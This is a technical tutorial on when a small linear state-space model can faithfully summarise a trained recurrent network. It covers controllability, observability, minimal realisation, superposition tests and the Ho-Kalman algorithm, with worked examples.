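# When a small linear state-space model faithfully summarises a trained recurrent network

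## Linear state-space models, recurrent networks and what a summary must preserve

A recurrent neural network is a program that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running record of it in a list of numbers, the hidden state. At each step the network combines its hidden state h with the current input u to produce the next hidden state h', and it computes an output y from the hidden state:

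h' = F(h, u),  y = G(h).

Training adjusts the parameters inside F and G until the outputs suit some task, such as judging whether a review is favourable. The network carries information from one word of a review to the next only through h, so people who want to know how the network works usually start there. But h is hard to interpret. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained several kinds of recurrent network on reviews and found the activity of individual units inscrutable at a glance. Yet in a network trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions in the space of hidden states accounted for about 90% of the variance. A much smaller model, called a surrogate in this field, might therefore be able to stand in for the network.

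A natural candidate is the linear state-space model:

x' = Ax + Bu,  y = Cx + Du.

The state x has n entries, and n is the order of the model. The matrix A carries the state forward, B feeds in the input, C reads the output off the state, and D passes the current input straight to the output. All four stay fixed over time. The surrogate needs a nonzero D if the network updates h before computing its output, because the current input then affects the current output. F can saturate or switch, but the linear model can only scale and add. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) points out that such a system has few qualitatively different behaviours: it decays, grows, oscillates or mixes these across directions, and if its parameters are finely tuned, it can also hold a value or sustain a steady oscillation. A person can understand the model completely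 because it has so few behaviours.

### State and impulse response

*Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963), the founding paper of this theory, describes the state as the least information about a system's past needed to predict how that past affects its future. Under this definition, an entry of x need not correspond to a unit of the network or to anything physical.

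An outside observer sees only the input u and the output y. Suppose the observer starts the model at rest, with x = 0, feeds in a single pulse of size 1 followed by zeros, and records the output. The pulse appears immediately in the output as D. It also enters the state as B, each later step multiplies it by A, and C reads out the result, so the recorded outputs are D, CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. This sequence is the impulse response, and its terms are usually called Markov parameters (De Schutter, 2000, *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory*). With several input channels, the observer pulses each in turn, and every parameter becomes a matrix.

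Because the model is linear, its response to any other input is a sum of shifted and scaled pulse responses:

y(t) = Du(t) + CBu(t−1) + CABu(t−2) + …

The Markov parameters determine the output for every input sequence if the model starts at rest. A realisation is any set of matrices (A, B, C, D) that produces a given sequence of Markov parameters. There are always many, because adding a state variable that connects to nothing leaves the Markov parameters unchanged.

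### What inputs reach and outputs reveal

A three-unit example shows what an impulse response can miss. The units are linear to keep the arithmetic visible:

h₁' = 0.5h₁ + u,  h₂' = 0.9h₂ + u,  h₃' = 0.8h₃,  y = h₁ + h₃.

From rest, h₃ stays at zero because no input feeds it. The unit h₂ responds to every input but never affects the output. A pulse produces the outputs 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, as in the one-variable model x' = 0.5x + u, y = x.

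Control theory has a name for each of h₁'s two connections. A model is controllable if some input sequence can steer it from any state to any other. This holds exactly when the matrix formed by placing B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side has rank n. Its columns are the directions in which an input pulse can move the state after one step, two steps and so on. *Linear State Space Systems & Realization Theory* (Willems, 2008) shows that n steps are enough, because once a further power of A adds no new dimension, no later power does, and there are only n dimensions. A model is observable if the inputs and outputs together determine the state it started in. This holds exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. In the three-unit example both matrices have rank 2, so the model fails the controllability test because of h₃ and the observability test because of h₂.

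A direction in state space is observable if it affects the output now or at any later time. Vyas and colleagues describe an example in motor cortex, where the activity that prepares an arm movement lies largely in directions that the muscles do not read out, yet sets the starting point for the movement. In a linear model, C maps such a direction to zero, but the direction is still observable if A later turns it into one that C does read.

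Kalman proved that a change of coordinates can always split the state of a linear system into four parts: controllable and observable, controllable only, observable only, and neither. This split is called the Kalman decomposition. In the example above the parts are already separate, but in general they are mixed across the variables one would naturally write down. In one of Kalman's own examples, a voltage source drives a circuit containing an inductor and a capacitor, balanced so that the circuit has a constant resistance. The inductor's flux and the capacitor's charge both respond to the voltage. In suitable units, their sum is controllable but not observable, and their difference is observable but not controllable. No part of the state is both, so from rest the current is proportional to the voltage, as in a resistor.

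His main result, which follows from the decomposition, is that the impulse response identifies the controllable and observable part of a system "and this part alone". Control engineers had been making mistakes by overlooking this limit. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blamed a number of inaccurate stability analyses on input-output descriptions that left out some of a system's dynamic modes.

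Researchers now ask the same questions about trained networks, including feedforward ones. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) treats layers as time steps and tests which hidden directions the input data excite, and which of those affect the network's output scores. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) scores each hidden unit by how easily the input moves it and how strongly it moves the output. Those scores hold only around a chosen operating point, and they change when units saturate. Reachability in a linear model is determined by its matrices, whereas in a nonlinear network it also depends on where the hidden state is and which inputs are tried. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) applies the two rank tests to a linear surrogate of a recurrent network, but even there it requires inputs rich enough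 to excite all N of the surrogate's state variables before they can be identified.

### The smallest realisation

A realisation is minimal, meaning no other realisation of the same impulse response has fewer state variables, exactly when it is both controllable and observable.

A realisation that fails either test is not minimal, because the Kalman decomposition isolates a part that one can delete without changing any Markov parameter. To prove the converse, Willems multiplies the stacked observability matrix by the controllability matrix. Every entry of the product has the form CAᵏB, so the product is a table of Markov parameters (a finite Hankel matrix), and all realisations of the same behaviour yield the same table. If a realisation of order n passes both tests, the table has rank n. Any other realisation of the same behaviour, with n₁ state variables, factors the table into two matrices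 with inner dimension n₁. The rank is therefore at most n₁, so n₁ cannot be smaller than n. The Ho-Kalman algorithm starts from such a table and recovers the state-space matrices.

Any two minimal realisations of the same behaviour differ only by an invertible change of coordinates S, which turns (A, B, C, D) into (SAS⁻¹, SB, CS⁻¹, D). Two teams could therefore each build a perfect minimal surrogate of the same network and publish matrices that look unrelated. An interpretation of "latent variable 2" may reflect one team's choice of coordinates rather than a property of the network. The order, the Markov parameters and the eigenvalues of A are the same in every minimal realisation.

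One can fix the axes of the state space by convention. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) uses "balanced" coordinates, which rank each state variable by its Hankel singular value. This number combines how strongly inputs drive the variable and how strongly outputs reflect it. It provides a graded measure instead of the yes-or-no result of a rank test, but it does not give the variables any meaning.

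### What the eigenvalues give

A linear summary is useful mainly because its n eigenvalues describe how long the model retains information and the periods at which it oscillates. A pattern in the state along an eigenvector of A is called a mode. Without input, each step multiplies the mode by its eigenvalue λ, so a factor of λᵏ remains after k steps. The mode's time constant is 1/|ln|λ||, the number of steps a decaying mode takes to shrink to about 37% of its size. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives a time constant of 1.4 steps, 0.9 gives 9.5, and 0.99 gives about 100. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe oscillations, with the angle of λ setting the period.

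To measure the memory of a trained network, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, on Yelp reviews. They then linearised it near hidden states that barely change when no input arrives. In the linearised system, the effect of a word k steps later is a sum of modes, each proportional to λᵏ for some eigenvalue λ. The slowest mode lasted around 1,000 tokens (roughly, words) and the next two around 100, while the average review was about 175 words long. Only a handful of modes could therefore carry information from the start of a review to its end. The linear models are local, so these figures describe the network near those hidden states.

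Eigenvalues can overstate a model's memory if they are read before the model is reduced to a minimal realisation. The three-unit example has eigenvalues 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, and the slowest of these corresponds to a time constant of 9.5 steps. But the effect of an input on the output decays with a time constant of only 1.4 steps, because the 0.9 mode never reaches the output. The minimal realisation has the single eigenvalue 0.5.

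### Markov parameters and the Markov property

The shared name misleads people, because the two ideas answer different questions. Markov parameters describe how a pulse travels from input to output. A process has the Markov property if its present value carries all the information its past holds about its future. Let w and v be independent noise, drawn afresh at each step, and compare two models:

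x' = 0.9x + w,  y = x

x' = 0.9x + w,  y = x + v

With w as the input, both models have the Markov parameters 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, but y has the Markov property only in the upper model. There y is the state itself, so earlier readings add nothing to a forecast. In the lower model each reading is noisy, so earlier readings help to estimate x and improve the forecast. The hidden x is Markov in both. *Probing the relationship between linear dynamical systems and low-rank recurrent neural network models* (Valente, Ostojic and Pillow, 2021) proves the general result that a latent linear dynamical system, with hidden linear dynamics and a noisy linear readout, usually produces non-Markov output, whereas the activity of a linear recurrent network with independent noise at each step is always Markov.

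### Three standards of faithfulness

A surrogate can match a network in three senses, and much confusion comes from proving one and claiming another.

- **Output faithfulness:** given the same inputs, the surrogate and the network produce the same outputs, to within a stated error.
- **State faithfulness:** one fixed map, the same for all inputs and times, turns the surrogate's state into the network's hidden state.
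- **Intervention faithfulness:** when someone changes the network's hidden state and makes the corresponding change in the surrogate, the two still agree afterwards.

The last of these requires a mapping from changes in one model to changes in the other. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) includes this mapping in its definition, and requires a reduced model to match the original network under corresponding manipulations of internal variables as well as on ordinary inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) states the condition as an equation. Intervening in the network and then translating the result into the simple model's variables must give the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the simple model.

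The three-unit example meets the output standard but fails the state and intervention standards. Its surrogate is x' = 0.5x + u, y = x, and from rest its outputs match the network's for every input sequence. The input sequences 2, 0 and 0, 1 both end with x = 1, but h₂ ends at 1.8 after the first and 1 after the second, so no function of x can recover the hidden state. Adding 1 to h₃ mid-run shifts the network's output by 1, then 0.8, then 0.64. Any change to x shifts the surrogate's output by an amount that halves at each step, so none can reproduce this effect. Deleting h₂ from the network would restore state faithfulness, since the hidden state would then always be (x, 0), but the surrogate would still fail the intervention standard.

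The surrogate here omits h₂ and h₃ because it is the minimal realisation, not because it was fitted badly. That omission is correct if only outputs from rest matter, but someone who plans to edit or silence parts of the hidden state also needs to know about the discarded parts.

In nonlinear systems, a model can also recover a hidden state accurately but get its dynamics wrong. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) trained models on simulated current and voltage from the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe a nerve impulse through three hidden "gate" variables, and then checked the models against the gates. With the voltage held under experimental control, a map from voltage and latent state recovered the fast gate with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Voltage alone gave 0.976, so the higher score overstates how much the latent state contributed. The rates of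 change that the models implied for that gate disagreed with the true equations. Zang and colleagues show that one part of the error in the rate of change is exactly the state error divided by the gate's time constant, so a small error in a fast variable produces a large error in its rate of change.

Interventions help to distinguish mechanisms, but only those that a model can represent. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, simulated three accounts of how a brain reaches a decision, which can produce indistinguishable trajectories without intervention. They then trained models on runs in which they had forced the hidden variables to new values. A linear model recovered the two accounts with linear dynamics. The third account has two stable resting states, one for each choice, and the linear model merged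 them into a single fixed point. More data would not have helped, because a linear system that stays put at two different states also stays put at every state on the line between them, so it cannot have two separate resting states.

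## Testing whether one linear model can reproduce the network

Before fitting a linear model, a researcher can check whether one of any order could match the network's outputs. The check only requires running the network on chosen inputs. It relies on the fact that a linear model's response is a weighted sum of its inputs, where each input's weight depends on how many steps ago it arrived and not on the other inputs. *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) derives this form for linear recurrent networks.

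### Scaling, superposition and delay

Most trained networks have bias terms, and some start from a nonzero hidden state, so they produce an output even when every input is zero. The tester records this zero-input response first and subtracts it from every later recording. In a linear model with a constant bias, the subtraction removes the effects of the bias and the starting state exactly, because both contribute the same amount to every run. The remainder, r(u), should then pass three tests:

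- **Scaling:** r(au) = a·r(u) for any number a.
- **Superposition:** r(u + v) = r(u) + r(v) for any two input sequences.
- **Time-invariance:** delaying the input by d steps delays the response by d steps and changes nothing else.

A single-unit network, h' = tanh(0.9h + u) with output h, is close to linear only for small inputs, because tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out towards −1 and 1. Starting from h = 0, one step gives tanh(u). Doubling the input from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the output from 0.0997 to 0.1974, which is 1% short of double. Doubling it from 1 to 2 raises the output from 0.762 to 0.964, which is 37% short. Superposition also fails by more when the inputs are large. Two pulses of 0.1 on successive steps leave h 0.9% below the sum of their separate effects, and two pulses of 1 leave it 31% below.

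A linear model could replace this unit if the inputs stay around 0.1, but not if they reach 1. The unit's response also depends on its current state. Just after a pulse of 1, an input of 0.1 raises the next state by 0.061, compared with 0.100 from rest. A test that used only small inputs from rest would not detect this difference.

Some nonlinear networks pass the scaling test. Since tanh(−u) = −tanh(u), the unit above passes for a = −1 however large the input is. A network of ReLU units (which pass positive values and replace negative ones with zero) passes for every positive a if it has no biases and starts at zero. It still fails superposition. For example, a single ReLU unit responds to inputs of 1 and −1 with 1 and 0, which sum to 1, but its response to the summed input of 0 is 0. The time-invariance test is the easiest to pass, because a trained network applies the same update at every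 step. A network can fail it only if its state drifts under zero input and its response depends on the state it has drifted to, which is another sign of nonlinearity.

Words can't be doubled, so they need a different version of the test. The tester can replace two words in a review, first separately and then together, and check whether the change from replacing both equals the sum of the two separate changes. In a linear model it always does, whatever numbers the model assigns to each word. A network that handles "not good" properly will fail, because the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" came before it.

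For numerical inputs, engineers often use sine waves. A linear time-invariant system cannot move power from one frequency to another, whereas a cubic function turns a wave of frequency ω into a mixture of ω and 3ω. *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting* (Schoukens, Vaes and Pintelon, 2016) recommends an input that sums many sines at odd multiples of a base frequency, with a few odd multiples left out. Even nonlinearities, such as squaring, then produce output at the even multiples, and odd ones, such as cubing, produce output at the omitted odd multiples. The size of the output at these frequencies gives an estimate of the error a linear model would make. A single sine is less reliable because the system's linear dynamics may damp the new frequencies before they reach the output (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019, *Nonlinear System Identification*).

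### Nonlinear encoders and readouts

A network can fail all of these tests and still have linear memory. Schoukens and Ljung give the example of an immersion heater. No linear model predicts the water temperature from the voltage, because the heating power is proportional to the square of the voltage. If one squares the voltage first, a linear model works. Engineers call this combination of a fixed nonlinearity followed by a linear system a Hammerstein model, and they call the reverse order a Wiener model.

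Trained networks often have an encoder that turns words or pixels into vectors before the recurrence starts, and a readout that turns the final state into a probability. The tester can work around them by applying the tests to the encoded inputs and to the score that the network computes just before converting it into a probability. If those tests succeed, the tester can claim only that the recurrence is linear given this encoder and this readout.

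Showing that a linear model can reproduce the network is almost uninformative if the readout is powerful enough. Orvieto, De and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* that one linear recurrent layer followed by a feedforward network can approximate any sufficiently regular map between sequences of finite length, if both are wide enough. The feedforward width that guarantees this grows with the sequence length and the required accuracy. The linear layer stores the input, and the feedforward network computes the output from it. In the simplest case, the input is one number per step and A is diagonal with N distinct eigenvalues. After k steps, the state is a fixed matrix times the list of k inputs, and if N is at least k, one can recover every input exactly from the state.

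If the inputs have no structure to exploit, this storage requires N to be at least the sequence length times the number of input channels. For a review of 128 words, each encoded as 100 numbers, that is 12,800 state variables. A linear core is therefore informative about a network only if it is small and its readout is simple.

A related theorem covers inputs that go on indefinitely. *Simple Cycle Reservoirs are Universal* (2023) credits Grigoryeva and Ortega with proving that a linear system with a polynomial readout can approximate any time-invariant system with fading memory, as long as the inputs are bounded. In *Echo state networks are universal* (2018), a system has fading memory if inputs that were close in the recent past lead to close outputs, even if they differed greatly in the distant past. A network that responds forever to a cue it received once does not have fading memory,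 so the theorem does not apply to it.

### Varying the number of nonlinear units

*Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* (Brenner and Koppe, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on which tasks need a nonlinear recurrence. In an almost-linear recurrent network (AL-RNN), P of the M hidden units are ReLUs and the rest are linear, so the recurrence is linear when P = 0. Brenner and Koppe trained networks with different values of P on the same tasks. They always used a linear readout, so any nonlinear computation had to happen in the recurrence.

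Nonlinear units made no detectable difference to test accuracy on IMDb film reviews (P = 0 versus P = 100, p = 0.20), though this does not prove that the two accuracies are equal. One slow mode accounted for 98% of the variance in the hidden state. The state moved mainly when the network processed strongly charged words such as "worst" or "terrible", and otherwise held its value, much as Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found in earlier sentiment networks. However, the encoder passed pretrained word vectors through a nonlinear feedforward network before they reached the recurrence, so the experiment shows that linear accumulation is enough once a nonlinear encoder has scored the words.

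Two other classification tasks, handwritten digits read pixel by pixel and spoken commands, benefited modestly from some nonlinear units. The remaining tasks separated the models much more clearly:

| Task and measure | Linear (P = 0) | Some nonlinear units | All units nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: symbols recalled | 58% | 92% (P = 3) | 39% |
| Addition: mean squared error | 0.15 | 0.0003 (P = 3) | 0.0007 |
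| Context-dependent integration: accuracy | about 50% | about 95% (P = 3) | about 95% |
| SCAN: whole sequences correct | 20–30% | over 99.9% (P = 32) | about 96% |

In the copy task, the network receives eight symbols drawn from a set of four and must reproduce them in order after a delay of 200 steps. Guessing would get 25% right. Brenner and Koppe's linear models never came close to a solution despite extensive tuning, but this was a failure of training, because a linear solution exists. The symbols can be stored in a ring of eight slots, each holding four numbers, whose contents move on by one slot at every step. This takes 32 linear state variables, fewer than the 50 units in these networks, and after any fixed delay each symbol arrives at a known slot at a known time. However, all the ring's eigenvalues have size exactly 1, so errors never die away, and Brenner and Koppe note that solutions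 of this kind are fragile. With a single ReLU unit, the network often achieved perfect recall by switching between one linear regime for the delay and another for reading and recalling symbols. If the delay varies from trial to trial, no linear solution exists, because the effect of a symbol on the output then has to depend on when the cue arrives.

In the SCAN task, a network translates commands such as "run opposite left after walk right" into sequences of actions. Brenner and Koppe used one AL-RNN to read the command and a second to produce the actions. Accuracy reached up to 99% when the first network was linear and the second had 64 nonlinear units, but it stayed below 80% whenever the second was linear. In this task, a linear surrogate might therefore replace the network that stores the command, but not the one that produces the actions.

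They also trained single networks on 11 cognitive tasks at once. Linear networks solved two of the tasks, and adding one ReLU unit improved performance on nearly all the others.

Brenner and Koppe trained every network from scratch and did not fit linear models to trained nonlinear ones, so their results are only limited evidence about surrogates. If a nonlinear network solves a task that no linear model can solve, no linear surrogate will match it. But even when a linear model can solve the task, it may not reproduce the network's outputs. Two sentiment models can be equally accurate and still disagree on particular reviews, so a nonlinear sentiment network would itself have to pass the superposition test before anyone replaced it with a linear one.

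### Why a linear model cannot add the marked numbers

In the addition task the network reads a stream of random numbers alongside a second channel, the mask, which is 1 at two random positions and 0 elsewhere. At the end it must output the sum of the two marked numbers. Brenner and Koppe prove that no linear recurrence with a linear readout can do this. Write aₜ for the number at step t and mₜ for the mask. Unrolling the network gives the final output as

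y = Σₜ (αₜaₜ + βₜmₜ) + γ,

where the network's matrices fix every αₜ and βₜ, and γ collects the effects of the bias and the starting state. The task requires aₜ to have a weight of 1 when step t is marked and 0 when it is not. But αₜ is the same in every trial, and the marks move.

Raising the tenth number by 1 should raise the answer by 1 if the tenth step is marked and leave it unchanged otherwise. By superposition, a linear model changes its answer by the same amount, α₁₀, in both cases. This is true however many state variables the model has, so a larger linear model would not help. The best it can do is average over the possible positions of the marks. If the numbers are uniform between 0 and 1 and both marks fall in the first 50 steps, the best weight for each of those 50 numbers is 2/50. The mean squared error is then 0.160, hardly better than the 0.167 from always answering 1. Brenner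 and Koppe's linear networks scored 0.15 ± 0.01.

One result in Brenner and Koppe's appendix seems to contradict the proof. They removed the activation functions from two multilayer architectures, S4 and the linear Transformer, and both still learned addition with errors of about 0.001 or less. They attribute this to the layered structure, but layers alone cannot explain it, because a stack of linear maps is itself a linear map with fixed weights, and the proof shows that such a map cannot solve the task. The linear Transformer multiplies quantities computed from the input by one another, so it is not linear in the input, and the S4 model must also have contained some nonlinear operation. The superposition test is therefore still needed for architectures that are called linear.

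A linear model fails at context-dependent integration for the same reason it fails at addition. In this task, a cue at the start determines whether the network should report the sign of the evidence that follows or the opposite sign. A linear model adds the effect of the cue to the effect of the evidence, so the cue can shift the answer but cannot reverse the effect of the evidence. This rules out a perfect score, but a linear model could still score 75% by following the evidence in one context and always giving the same answer in the other. Standard classification training does not find this solution, because on balanced data a linear model's loss is lowest when it ignores both cue and evidence, which leaves accuracy at 50%. The accuracy of a trained linear model can therefore understate the accuracy that linear models can reach.

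In a version of this task based on rat experiments, the rats had to respond to a sound according to either its side or its pitch, depending on the current rule. Brenner and Koppe's main text reports that linear models perform at chance on this version too, but their appendix reports about 87% accuracy for linear models trained on the task and the neural recordings together. These models answered "go" to every sound that was on the left or low in pitch, whatever the rule. That is correct for all the simple sounds and three-quarters of the combined ones, or 87.5% overall if the four types of trial block are equally common. The appendix also reports that linear models with three state variables often solved the task perfectly when trained on behaviour alone. This is hard to reconcile with the additivity argument, unless the timing of the decisions revealed the rule.

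### Behaviour that requires a nonlinear update

Linear dynamics also cannot produce some kinds of behaviour that a network may show without any changing input. Durstewitz (2017), in *A state space approach for piecewise-linear recurrent neural networks*, gave the standard list when arguing that neuroscientists should move beyond linear latent models:

- **Several separate stable states.** Theories of working memory often rely on these, with one state for each remembered item. A linear model merges them into one, as in the decision-making example of Tolle and colleagues.
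- **Stable limit cycles.** These are oscillations that return to the same size after a disturbance. A linear system can oscillate steadily, but if a disturbance doubles the oscillation, it stays doubled.
- **Chaos.** In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate exponentially while all of them stay within bounds. In a linear system the gap between two trajectories follows the matrix A alone, so if it grows exponentially, it grows without limit.

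A nonlinear readout does not add any of these to the underlying state, because it only changes how the state maps to the output. Schoukens and Ljung similarly argue that an engineering model needs a nonlinearity inside its feedback loop to reproduce chaos or a resonance whose frequency shifts with the strength of the input.

The list describes what nonlinear networks can do, but a particular network may do none of these things. Durstewitz conceded that linear models are often enough to extract smooth, low-dimensional trajectories from recordings. When he fitted his nonlinear model to recordings from rats performing a working-memory task, the fitted models rarely had more than one stable state. They mostly held information through slow dynamics, which a linear model can imitate.

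### One context or one operating range

Many networks that fail the test overall pass it when part of the input is held fixed. In Brenner and Koppe's suite, some tasks have two versions, one requiring a response towards a stimulus and the other a response away from it. A linear network can learn either version alone but not both, because it would have to flip its response according to context. The addition task also becomes linear if the marks never move, because the two marked steps then always have a weight of 1 and the others 0. To test for this, one holds the cue or mask fixed, records the network's response to it alone, subtracts that response instead of the zero-input response, and checks superposition for the remaining inputs. If the network passes in each context, a separate linear model for each may be enough, together with an account of how the network switches between them.

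Engineers routinely work this way. Schoukens, Vaes and Pintelon describe a diesel engine whose designers used a set of linear models, each covering part of the range of speeds and loads. Around one operating point, the nonlinear part of the response was about a tenth of the linear part, so a control engineer could use the linear model there and allow for errors of up to 10%.

A linear approximation can fail quickly outside the range of inputs used to fit it. In another of Schoukens and Ljung's experiments, a linear model fitted to a circuit that mimics a stiffening spring predicted the output reasonably well for inputs as strong as those in the fitting data, but its errors became very large when the inputs grew stronger. Even within the fitted range, the standard formulas understated the model's uncertainty, because they treat the nonlinear part of the response as random noise. Schoukens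 and Ljung advise repeating the fit on fresh inputs of the kind the model will be used on, and taking the error bars from how much the results vary.

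## Building the smallest linear model from impulse responses

Once a network has passed the superposition test, overall or in one context, the next step is to find the matrices of a linear model that matches it. The Ho-Kalman algorithm does this by computing a minimal realisation from a list of Markov parameters. B. L. Ho found the method in 1965 and published it with Kalman in 1966. Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, restates it with proofs and notes that Youla and Tissi, and separately Silverman, reached the basic results at almost the same time.

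A linear network with three separate units shows each step:

h₁' = 0.9h₁ + u,  h₂' = 0.5h₂ + u,  h₃' = 0.99h₃ + u,  y = h₁ + h₂.

In matrix form, A = diag(0.9, 0.5, 0.99), B = (1, 1, 1), C = (1, 1, 0) and D = 0. If the system starts at rest and receives a pulse of size 1, the output k steps after its first response is 0.9ᵏ + 0.5ᵏ. The Markov parameters after D are therefore 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.854, 0.7186 and so on, and the algorithm uses only these numbers.

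### Filling the Hankel matrix

The first step is to arrange the numbers in a Hankel matrix. Each column stands for a pulse at some time in the past, and each row for an output reading now or later, with no further input:

| | Pulse 1 step ago | Pulse 2 steps ago | Pulse 3 steps ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output now | 2 | 1.4 | 1.06 |
| Output 1 step ahead | 1.4 | 1.06 | 0.854 |
| Output 2 steps ahead | 1.06 | 0.854 | 0.7186 |

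Each entry depends only on the total time between pulse and reading, so entries are equal along each diagonal from lower left to upper right. With one input and one output, the table is symmetric, so rows and columns can swap roles. With several inputs or outputs, each entry becomes a small matrix. For networks that read symbols, strings replace pulses and readings, and the rows usually correspond to the past strings.

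The second step is to find the rank. The first two columns are not multiples of each other, and the third equals 1.4 times the second minus 0.45 times the first, so the rank is 2. Adding rows and columns does not raise it, because 0.9 and 0.5 both solve λ² = 1.4λ − 0.45, so every later coefficient follows from the two before it by the same rule.

### Why the rank equals the minimal order

Willems proved that no realisation can have fewer state variables than the rank. We still have to show that a realisation with exactly that many exists.

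Each column lists the future outputs that one past pulse produces. By superposition, any mixture of past inputs produces the same mixture of columns. In the example, all possible futures therefore lie in a plane, so two numbers are enough to identify a future and can serve as the state. When a step passes without input, the first entry of the future drops off and the rest move up one place. This shift is linear and keeps futures inside the plane, so it can be described by a 2 × 2 matrix, which is A. B is the future that a pulse one step ago produces, and C reads off the first entry. The same construction works for any finite rank.

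Kronecker proved the underlying theorem for power series in the nineteenth century. For one input and one output, the coefficients g₁, g₂, g₃, … define the series g₁/z + g₂/z² + g₃/z³ + … . This series equals a ratio of two polynomials exactly when the infinite Hankel matrix has finite rank, and the rank is the degree of the denominator after common factors cancel. In the example, the ratio is (2z − 1.4)/(z² − 1.4z + 0.45), whose denominator has degree 2 and roots 0.9 and 0.5.

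### Recovering A, B and C

The third step is to factor the table into an observability part O, whose rows are C, CA and so on, and a controllability part Q, whose columns are B, AB and so on. The top-left 2 × 2 block already has the full rank:

H = OQ = [[2, 1.4], [1.4, 1.06]].

Moving every entry forward by one time step gives the shifted matrix, which contains one extra factor of A:

H₊ = OAQ = [[1.4, 1.06], [1.06, 0.854]].

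So A = O⁻¹H₊Q⁻¹, with pseudo-inverses if the factors are not square. C is the first row of O, and B is the first column of Q.

Any factorisation with inner dimension 2 will do. The simplest sets O to the identity matrix and Q to H, which gives

A = H₊H⁻¹ = [[0, 1], [−0.45, 1.4]],  B = (2, 1.4),  C = (1, 0).

With this choice, x₁ is the current output, and x₂ is the output one step later if no input arrives. Multiplying B by A repeatedly gives (1.4, 1.06), then (1.06, 0.854). The first entries of these vectors are the measured coefficients. The eigenvalues of A are 0.9 and 0.5.

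A different factorisation gives different matrices with the same eigenvalues. De Schutter says that Ho and Kalman did not prescribe a factorisation, and recommends the singular value decomposition (SVD) as the most numerically reliable. The SVD factors H as UΣVᵀ, where Σ is a diagonal matrix of the singular values in descending order. Setting O = UΣ^½ and Q = Σ^½Vᵀ gives the balanced coordinates mentioned earlier.

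### The missing third unit

The third unit has a time constant of about 100 steps, ten times that of the first, but it does not appear in the realisation because it has no effect on the output.

Someone who studied the hidden state directly would probably notice h₃ first. If the inputs are independent random numbers, h₃ accounts for 88% of the total variance across the three units. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, would therefore pick out a direction close to h₃, and the network would appear to accumulate evidence over 100 steps. A decoder trained on the hidden state could also recover information about old inputs from h₃. But the effect of an input on the output falls to 1% of its initial size within about 40 steps, so the hidden state retains information about inputs long after they have stopped having much effect on the output.

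The rank also depends on which outputs the researcher records. Recording h₃ as a second output would make the rank 3. The hidden state of a trained network may feed several readouts or a further layer, and a surrogate built from only one of these outputs can omit memory that the others use.

The minimal model can also merge several units into one variable. If h₁ and h₂ both had an eigenvalue of 0.9, the response would be 2 × 0.9ᵏ and the rank would be 1. A hundred units with the same time constant could reduce to one variable, so the order of the minimal model doesn't indicate how many units contribute to the response.

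### Measuring the coefficients of a trained network

The most direct way to get Markov parameters from a trained network is to add pulses to its input. The tester holds the input constant until the hidden state settles, records the output, then repeats the run with a small pulse of size ε added at one step. The difference between the two outputs, divided by ε, estimates the impulse response.

The linear model describes the network near that operating point. For example, around h = 0, the unit h' = tanh(0.9h + u) from the previous section responds to a very small pulse with 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. A steady input of about 0.1 moves its resting state to 0.5, where tanh is flatter, and the response becomes 0.75, 0.51, 0.34. The time constant drops from 9.5 steps to 2.5. So an input too small to matter as a single pulse can change the linear model considerably if it persists.

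A larger pulse size ε reduces the effect of measurement noise but increases the error from nonlinearity. If each reading has a random error of size σ, dividing by ε turns it into an error of σ/ε. For the tanh unit at rest, nonlinearity makes the first coefficient too low by about ε²/3. The sum of the two errors is smallest when ε³ = 1.5σ. For σ = 0.001, the best ε is about 0.11 and the combined error is about 0.013. A network that runs without injected noise has only rounding error, roughly 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic, so the best ε is about 0.005 and the combined error is about 0.00003. Away from h = 0 the response also contains a term in ε², which adds an error proportional to ε to the estimate. Sending pulses of +ε and −ε and halving the difference between the responses cancels that term.

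The other approach is to feed in random numbers and regress the output on recent inputs. Oymak and Ozay (2018), in *Non-asymptotic Identification of LTI Systems from a Single Trajectory*, analyse this method for noisy linear systems. They cut one long run into N overlapping windows of T steps and fit all T coefficients by least squares. With p input channels, the error scales roughly as √(Tp/N) and is proportional to the ratio of noise size to input size. Making the inputs ten times larger therefore reduces the error as much as collecting a hundred times more data.

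That advice fails for a nonlinear network, because larger inputs change the quantity the regression estimates. Consider a unit that outputs tanh(u). With very small random inputs, regression gives a coefficient near 1, the slope at zero. With normally distributed inputs of variance 1, it gives 0.61, the average slope over those inputs. More data would make the estimate of 0.61 more precise but would not move it towards 1. Each coefficient is correct for its own range of inputs, which is another reason to fit on inputs like those the surrogate will handle.

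The window must also be long enough for the effects of inputs from before it to die out, because the regression treats whatever remains of them as noise. A mode with eigenvalue 0.9 decays to 1% in 44 steps, but one with eigenvalue 0.99 takes 458. Resetting the network, where possible, avoids this problem. For a run that starts at rest, *Dynamic Shape Control of Soft Robots Enabled by Data-Driven Model Reduction* (2025) writes the outputs as the Markov parameters multiplied by a triangular matrix of delayed inputs, with no term for earlier inputs. If there is one input channel and the first input is not zero, these equations have exactly one solution.

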